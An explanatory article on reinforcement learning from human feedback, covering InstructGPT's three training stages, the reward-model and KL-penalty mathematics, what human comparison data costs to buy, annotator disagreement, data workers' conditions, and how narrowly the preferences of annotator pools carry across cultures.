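# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its cost, its instability and how far it carries across cultures

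## How a model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer, and the language model is then trained further to produce answers that score well. Researchers developed the method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games and later used it for summarising text. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

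Language models need training on human preferences because of how they start out. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web. A model with only this training continues a text, which is not the same as answering a question. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush's name and continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other training after pretraining, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

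Most later work starts from the three-stage procedure used to train InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. This section uses that prompt to illustrate all three stages.

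### Supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators. In the first stage, they wrote answers to prompts. For the bear prompt, an annotator writes a story, and training raises the probability that GPT-3 assigns to each successive token of it. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. The annotators also wrote most of the prompts, because users of the original GPT-3 rarely submitted prompts phrased as instructions.

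The model mainly learns to respond to requests. In one hand-picked example from the InstructGPT paper, the prompt is a request in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story-writing assignments, while the fully trained InstructGPT began the story.

Imitation teaches the model one acceptable story token by token, but gives no information about which of two acceptable stories is better or what a bad one looks like. Comparisons provide that information, and they apply to the whole answer at once. As Lambert notes, it is also far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, so an annotator who could never write a charming story about a bear can still pick the more charming of two.

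### From comparisons to a score

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes several bear stories and an annotator ranks them. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts and showed annotators between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The extra comparisons add less information than the same number of independent ones would, because they all concern the same few texts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one large pool, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data at the expense of new cases) after a single pass. They prevented this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

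The reward model is itself a language model with a new final layer. Where the original layer produced probabilities for the next token, the new one produces a single number, r. Annotators' choices do not come as numbers of this kind, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

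The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose one bear story scores 2 and another scores 1. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will prefer the first story 73% of the time. With no gap the prediction is 50%, with a gap of 2 it is 88%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Because the predictions depend only on the gaps, adding ten points to every story's score would leave them unchanged, and a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. OpenAI chose to set zero at the average score of the annotators' own demonstrations.

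Training then looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. With x for the prompt, y_w for the answer that won and y_l for the one that lost, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, averaged over all comparisons. If the annotator's choice scores one point higher than the other response, the loss for that comparison is 0.31. If the two scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the other response scores one point higher, it is 1.31. Each training step moves the scores in the direction that reduces the average loss.

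The resulting score is a rough measure of human preferences. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and in a side experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the annotators whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy. The reward model has to reduce disagreements, whatever their cause, to one number per answer, a difficulty discussed in a later section.

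### Reinforcement learning against the score

The third stage needs prompts but no new human judgements. The model in training, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model from the first stage. It writes a bear story, the reward model scores the story, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring stories more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has its own section below. The InstructGPT runs repeated this cycle for 256,000 sampled answers, using about 31,000 customer prompts.

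Chasing the score alone would ruin the model. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that pure reward maximisation ends in a degenerate distribution: the policy would write its single highest-scoring bear story every time. There is a second danger. The reward model has learned from stories of the kind that the fine-tuned model writes, and its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model:

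maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average, over answers the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical.

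The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, so one point of reward offset the penalty for a log-ratio of 50 between the probabilities the two models gave a response. For a 200-token story about a bear, that is a rise of about 28% in the probability of each token, on average. The penalty was weak enough that the policy could move far from the reference model.

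This objective has an exact best solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The ideal policy gives each possible bear story the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference". A smaller β makes the tilt steeper. If the reference model is equally likely to write two stories and one scores a point higher, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring story 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, 7.4 times as often when it is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when it is 0.1. A very large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged, while a β near zero brings back the single repeated story. At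 InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ratio has 22 digits, so the formula is more useful for showing the direction in which training pushes the model than for describing the finished model.

Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is a prior belief about how to answer, the reward is evidence, and the ideal policy is the updated belief. On this reading, the penalty is part of the goal rather than a correction added to it. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over all possible answers, so PPO can only approach the ideal policy step by step. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to make Z(x) cancel out, which led to a simpler method that a later section covers.

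Even with the KL penalty, InstructGPT's scores fell on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising β to strengthen the penalty reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better, and the models that OpenAI calls InstructGPT were trained this way.

The procedure clearly succeeded on human preference, the measure it was designed to improve. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to steer it. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most test prompts came from people already using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The reinforcement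 learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Where human preferences still count

A program can score a solution to a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the known one, and can score code by running it against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the cycle of the third stage but replaces the reward model with a check of this kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, says that the check costs almost nothing, returns the same score every time, and gives the policy fewer loopholes than a learned approximation does. The guide advises making a task checkable if at all possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

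A program can check that a story about a bear's friendship with a seal is under 300 words or entirely in lower case, but not that the friendship is touching. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. The textbook's example is a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, while another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through and then rest. Neither reply is incorrect, so choosing between them requires a judgement about manner.

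In 2026, RLHF is one of several components of model training. Training for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularised verifiable rewards, still ended with a stage that combined these rewards with reward models of general preferences. According to Lambert, the developers of three more recent models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, trained separate specialist models for different domains (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for each of the others) and then trained one final model to match them all.

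The KL penalty has become less common. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert links the change to verifiable rewards, which are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. The penalised objective is still the right starting point for understanding RLHF, where the score is learned and can be wrong, but it no longer describes all reinforcement learning on language models.

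The amount of human judgement that goes into the leading models is not public, and Lambert writes that the balance between comparisons from people and from AI judges is unknown for the latest ones. There is clearly demand for human comparisons, at least for testing models. Arena, which grew out of a public site where visitors compare anonymous models' answers, was earning at a rate of about $100 million a year in 2026, about eight months after it began selling such tests to businesses.

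### Where the practical problems arise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is expensive, can be unstable and relies on the preferences of a narrow group of people. The cost arises mainly in the second stage, because people must read and judge the answers. Lambert puts a fairly small contract for comparisons at around $500,000, and OpenAI saved money by having most comparisons judged by only one annotator each. Instability occurs mainly in the third stage, where the policy, the reward it earns and the text it trains on all change together, but it can begin earlier. OpenAI found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable and used one with 6 billion parameters throughout.

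The choice of annotators and prompts in the first two stages narrows the range of preferences a model learns, but this becomes apparent only when people elsewhere use the model. InstructGPT's annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of its data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the model on annotators who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 individuals, but weak evidence about other cultures, since both groups came from the same two suppliers.

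## Buying human comparisons and what they cost

A team that wants human comparisons can hire its own annotators, but teams usually buy them from a data vendor, a company that recruits people, sets them the task and delivers their judgements. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the best known. The cost depends on how long each judgement takes, who makes it and how many are usable.

### From contract to delivery

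Lambert, who commissioned human data while working at the AI company Hugging Face, describes a seller's market. Vendors can organise only a limited number of annotators at once, and they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. They often discount the first batches to win a customer. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to release openly what it makes with the data. For work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the buyer has to reserve annotators weeks ahead and cannot easily postpone the work.

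Buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them; Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* offers a recovered copy. A more recent paper from the chip company NVIDIA, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), includes the guidelines behind an open dataset of 40,476 human comparisons. Annotators had to skip any task that contained personal details, asked for medical or legal advice, called for an answer of more than 2,000 words or depended on events after July 2024. For the remaining tasks, they rated each answer on five qualities and explained the rating, then compared the two answers on a six-step scale and explained their choice. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools. People judging code also checked whether it had enough comments,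 and people judging other languages marked down answers written in the wrong language.

Comparisons are usually delivered weekly, and the $500,000 contract in Lambert's example runs for six weeks. In the first weeks, the buyer reads the early batches, finds where annotators have misunderstood the instructions, and corrects them. Much of this early data is discarded. By the fourth or fifth week the new comparisons should be improving the model, but the buyer can only see this if its training and testing software is already running. A team doing this for the first time may not be ready, and then spends the last weeks paying for comparisons between answers from a model it does not trust. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model.

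Quality checks continue throughout. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed every annotation, and the vendor removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness ratings, measured by weighted Cohen's κ, rose from 0.465 to 0.706. This measure is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

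The choice of vendor also affects the data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of building its chat model of that name, reports that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators mostly called one answer clearly better, while annotators from a second vendor, Translated, tended to rate the two answers about equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, but Translated's annotators also worked on different and possibly easier prompts.

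### Why the data goes stale

Comparisons become less useful as the policy's answers grow less like the ones that were compared. Meta's developers found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers from a newer version of the policy, so before each new round of tuning they collected new comparisons of answers from the latest Llama 2. In total, they collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches and produced five successive versions of the model.

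In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during a single reinforcement learning run, and paused the run whenever too few new labels had come in. After collecting some labels at the start, they planned to gather three quarters of the rest by the run's halfway point. Collecting labels during the run mattered for summarising but made little difference for simpler style tasks.

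Lambert uses "on-policy" loosely here to mean that the answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one. Human demonstrations do not become outdated in the same way, because supervised fine-tuning does not contrast the model's own answers with each other. A team can therefore buy demonstrations once, without the time pressure, but has to budget for buying comparisons repeatedly.

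Open datasets spare a team the expense of buying comparisons, but the comparisons still go out of date. HelpSteer3-Preference is one of the largest recent open collections of human comparisons. It drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and its licence allows commercial use. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model can pick the better answer, about ten points above the previous best. But the answers come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so a team training a newer model gets well-checked judgements about text that its own model may never write.

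### Choices that change the price

Developers must choose how many answers to show annotators at once. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked several answers to each prompt, which yields many comparisons. Meta showed its annotators only two, mainly so that the same amount of annotation would cover more varied prompts.

Annotators can compare answers or give each one a mark, and comparing usually produces more agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts judging the aesthetic quality of images, agreement was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for comparisons worked out from the experts' marks. Comparisons also pick up differences that marks miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators do both. When two answers had received the same mark for helpfulness, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

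Asking annotators how much better the preferred answer is adds very little work. Wang and colleagues used the strength labels from HelpSteer2-Preference to weight the reward model's loss, so that a comparison labelled "much better" counted three times as much as one labelled "slightly better". The model's score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 91.5 to 92.7.

Forbidding ties saves less than it seems to, because the buyer still pays for close calls. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had to choose a side, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. Even so, in 22% of the tasks that survived an earlier filter, the annotators split and their average judgement rounded to zero. The researchers left those tasks out of training.

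Asking annotators to explain their choices adds little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who were reading long answers about documents. Choosing between answers took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and said why, the average was 455 seconds, only 9% more, because most of the time goes on reading. The researchers had a model rewrite the disliked passages and trained on the before-and-after pairs. In human comparisons, the resulting model beat one trained on choices alone, but the test used an 8-billion-parameter model and only 40 prompts, and the lead barely exceeded the statistical uncertainty.

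The benefit came from using the reasons that way. Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same kind of model trained to give only the choice scored 90.0.

### How disagreement limits what money buys

People often disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days after first making them. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

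A little arithmetic shows what this means for a budget. Suppose that people have a stable preference, and that each judgement matches it with probability p, independently of the others. Two judgements then agree when both match or neither does:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so one judgement in five is wrong. If three people with the same preference judge the pair and the majority decides, the result is right 90% of the time. This triples the price and raises accuracy by about ten points. Adding two more people raises accuracy to 94%, a gain of less than five points.

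By the same reasoning, data with low agreement can still be useful, because many weak judgements together can show which kind of output is better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs of known higher and lower quality and picked the better one two times in three on average. Two annotators favoured the same side only 55% of the time, although they saw different examples of each task. That is close to what the formula predicts if each annotator independently picks the better output at that average rate.

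Averaging annotators' judgments doesn't cancel errors that lean the same way. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent annotators in two datasets were biased in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Hiring more annotators of the same kind would have made the original verdicts look firmer without correcting them. When people disagree because they want different things, paying for more comparisons measures the split more precisely but doesn't remove it.

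Published agreement figures can hide how much annotators disagreed. Agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference rose from a raw 0.489 to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgements for each task, discarded the 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart, and then discarded the ties. HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 comes after similar filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives raw figures of 0.268 for MultiPref, another human dataset, and 0.389 for preferences inferred from HelpSteer2's ratings.

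Filtering itself produces some of the high agreement measured afterwards. In an audit of HelpSteer3, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 100% agreement when the check reused the judgements that had produced the label. Filtering may well improve the training data, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence of how reliably people judge, and the buyer has still paid for the discarded data. HelpSteer2-Preference kept about 70% of its tasks.

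There are also limits to what more data can do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports almost no gain from adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set for training reward models. Accuracy improved steadily with curated pairs, most of them selected automatically with guidance from a much smaller set that people had checked.

Very small purchases can also be wasted. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on different amounts of human data and had an AI judge compare their answers with reference answers. One of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, won 41% of comparisons on summarising before this training. With 230 human examples it won 20%. It needed about 6,000 to recover its starting score, and reached 53% with 12,000. The other two models started close to zero on this task, so their scores could barely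 fall, but they hardly improved until the largest purchase, of 10,000 examples. A well-run collection can remain useful at a much larger scale. Llama 2's reward models were still improving with more than a million comparisons.

### Two worked budgets

A rough budget follows from five numbers:

cost = usable comparisons × (minutes per judgement / 60) × hourly pay × (1 + overhead) / share kept

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying crowd workers on Prolific, a British platform for online studies, £9 an hour (about $12) to label comments. The platform charged a further third. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, the plain choice took about seven minutes.

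Expert pay is much higher. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally of advertised rates, put the median for mathematics and science work open to US residents at $90 an hour on 4 December 2026. Fifteen minutes per judgement is a cautious guess. In Toloka's *Modeling human preference*, a vendor's account of one of its own projects, annotators took 10 to 15 minutes to apply five criteria and write a reason, and were told to skip questions that needed university-level knowledge.

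Both budgets assume that 70% of comparisons are kept, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. The expert budget also assumes Prolific's overhead of a third, because vendors do not publish their margins on expert work.

| | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Usable comparisons wanted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Minutes per judgement | 7 | 15 |
| Hourly pay | $12 | $90 |
| Pay for 10,000 judgements | $14,000 | $225,000 |
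| With overhead of one third | $18,700 | $300,000 |
| Total if 70% is usable | $26,700 | $429,000 |
| Cost per usable comparison | $2.70 | $43 |
| Same, with three people judging each pair | $8 | $129 |

The last row is fairer, because NVIDIA's researchers needed three to five people to judge each task before they could discard 30% of the tasks. On these figures, $500,000 would buy about 62,000 crowd comparisons with three judgements each, or about 3,900 from experts. Expert comparisons cost 16 times as much, mostly because experts are paid more and partly because each comparison takes longer. If half of the expert comparisons were unusable, rather than 30%, a single-judgement comparison would cost $60 instead of $43.

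Pay alone comes to $1.40 per crowd judgement, in line with other estimates. Banerjee and colleagues divided the crowdworker bill for a 2022 project by the number of examples it produced and got $1.30 to $1.55. The Skywork developers report a lower figure of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, using fewer than 20 trained annotators who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each. Labels from AI judges cost a small fraction of any of these amounts.

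### Where the money goes in 2026

Advertised pay varies widely for similar work. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at another vendor, Volga Partners. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, gives hourly rates of $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physics specialist and up to $120 for a software engineer. At $400 an hour, the budget above comes to about $190 per single-judgement comparison.

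Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story in The Star. That is about $133 per person per day, and close to $1.5 billion a year. Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025), a recruitment company's blog post, gives a second-hand figure from a TIME investigation, which put each leading lab's spending on human-made data at roughly $1 billion a year.

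Much of this money pays for things other than comparisons, such as rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge can use to score answers to a particular question. An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 carried in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. Each task took hours, so at professional rates one can cost hundreds of dollars. The ideal answer can also serve as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. According to the investigation, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such work because fields such as financial analysis and advertising have no automatic way to check answers.

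Training environments are another large expense. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the result. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. Most prices were between $200 and $2,000 per task, and a detailed copy of a product such as the messaging service Slack could cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights raised the price four- to fivefold. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

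No public figure separates spending on preference comparisons from other spending on human data. Headlines about billions spent on human data are therefore a poor guide to what RLHF costs, and a high hourly rate may well be for work on rubrics or environments.

### What data workers report

Most data workers do not earn the advertised rates. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 long interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% were paid for the wait. A worker with the median wage and paid hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.80 an hour overall.

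Better-paid work can be just as insecure. A writer called Katya by The Verge and New York Magazine lost her content marketing work to AI and joined the rubric project at Mercor, after agreeing to install monitoring software on her computer. The project stopped two days later and was cancelled within days. She had been counting on the money for a flat deposit. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes between the contract and the first briefing, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake.

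These conditions plausibly lower the quality of the data, because buyers depend on workers having time to read and understanding the instructions. Among workers who had a time estimate for each task, more than half told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A person who has five minutes for a comparison that takes seven will skim, and longer or better-formatted answers tend to look good to someone skimming. The survey recorded workers' opinions and did not measure errors, and the organisations behind it campaign for better conditions.

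Toloka limited each annotator to 30 tasks a day to keep a few fast workers from dominating the dataset. Translated, which supplied HelpSteer3-Preference's multilingual annotators, restricts new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for work. It says its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage.

### Is human data more expensive than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies with the total computing cost of training six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The revenue was 3.1 times the computing cost.

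The two totals cover different things. The vendors' revenue comes from all their customers and every kind of data. The computing total covers only the final training run of each model and leaves out failed runs, experiments, salaries and data centre construction. Zhu and Kang state this limit. Their two case studies depend on an assumed price. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, they multiplied 140,000 training samples by $100 each and got $14 million, compared with $500,000 for computing. MiniMax has not disclosed what it paid, and the estimate assumes that people labelled every sample.

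Sceptics point out that spending on human data looks small compared with everything a lab spends on research, including its researchers and the computing for their experiments. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed for environments is about 5% of that, although the two companies differ in size. Spending on human data can be small by this measure and still large compared with the final training run, which accounts for only a small part of a lab's research computing.

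The sceptics also estimate that AI progress would slow by less than a quarter if each company held its payments to human experts for making data at around $100 million a year. They argue that AI systems increasingly produce training data themselves, that much human labelling requires sound judgement more than rare expertise, and that skills learned in one field carry over to others. This is an informed guess, and no lab has published an experiment that would test it. High spending would not refute it, since companies can spend heavily on data that contributes little to progress.

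In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate the cost of paying people to write all the text a model learns from, including the books and web pages used in pretraining. For the 64 models they studied, it would be 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training. Developers do not pay this, and Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that developers should compensate writers.

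Small teams usually spend more on people than on computing. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. At the rate in the crowd budget above, 10,000 human comparisons would cost $26,700. PPO needs much more computing than this kind of fine-tuning, but at this scale it usually still costs less than the comparisons.

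## Choosing who compares and which answers they see

A team's budget determines how many comparisons it can buy, but the preferences those comparisons record depend on who the annotators are and which answers they see together for each prompt (the candidate set). A team can recruit a varied group of annotators and still miss a common preference if none of those answers reflects it.

### Who labelled the early datasets

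OpenAI picked InstructGPT's annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on both tasks. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI asked them which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because it could not legally hire people by demographic group.

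Nineteen of the roughly 40 annotators answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences of people other than the annotators also shaped the model. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The customers whose prompts OpenAI used came from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The instructions also changed, so that annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models.

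Anthropic's early data came from an even smaller group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes about 30 regular workers, half from the freelance site Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the United States. The Mechanical Turk workers took on more tasks and were paid per task, which rewarded quick conversations. In a typical week, these roughly 15 people made 80–85% of the group's comparisons.

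Other datasets of the period had similar limits. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States to try to provoke harmful answers, but *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that a minority of them produced the overwhelming majority of the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the annotators for OpenAI's summarising work had varied backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American.

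The researchers had good reasons to keep these groups small. They wanted to find out whether the method worked at all, and they could talk every day to a few dozen people doing the task regularly. But nobody can tell from such data how a different group would have chosen.

### What PRISM found about differences between people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to measure how much the choice of annotators matters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. In the United Kingdom and the United States they drew samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, aiming for at least 300 people in each country. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with quotas, because most of Prolific's workers outside those two countries live in Europe and North America.

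Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a language model should behave. They then held six conversations with models: two about anything they liked, two related to their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidance on what made a reply good. They linked every rating to the participant's pseudonymous profile.

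Participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful. On average, they rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100, with little spread. They disagreed much more about whether a model's values should align with their own, rating this 54 on average, with answers ranging widely in both directions.

Participants' backgrounds had some influence on what they talked about. Older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But a mixture of people raised most topics, so the researchers could compare ratings on the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Even when their prompts were nearly identical, people differed in which replies they preferred.

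The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who judged them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, while Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia and PaLM 2 four places lower among those from the United States. Some of this movement is probably chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, the top ten models were almost tied, and the leader changed from draw to draw.

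Their last experiment is closer to what happens in RLHF, where a few people's choices determine the model that everyone gets. They let a small panel pick its favourite model, then checked how the wider population had rated that model. Smaller panels made worse choices more often. In the United States, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that the population rated lower than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that did well on the population average but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, so no panel could have found a model that most people would choose.

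PRISM reached far more kinds of people than the earlier datasets, but its participants are not representative of the world's population. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that more than 65% of them are white and over 40% come from the United States or the United Kingdom.

### What the candidate sets leave out

Some people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator picks the best of them, and the dataset records a preference for a secular answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to introduce a large study at Meta of how often candidate answers leave out the kind people want.

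The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region, and the American one also by race. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language.

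Every prompt came with four short answers. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, drafted answers reflecting different values, and the researchers picked three by hand: one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the model's default answer.

Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy, acceptance of social change). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions).

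A participant scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one. Each person's position on each of the two dimensions was their average score. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers fell clearly into each of the four combinations.

The models showed no such spread. Zhang and colleagues had 21 leading models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Of the people, 59% were more traditional than all 21 models, more survival-oriented than all 21, or both.

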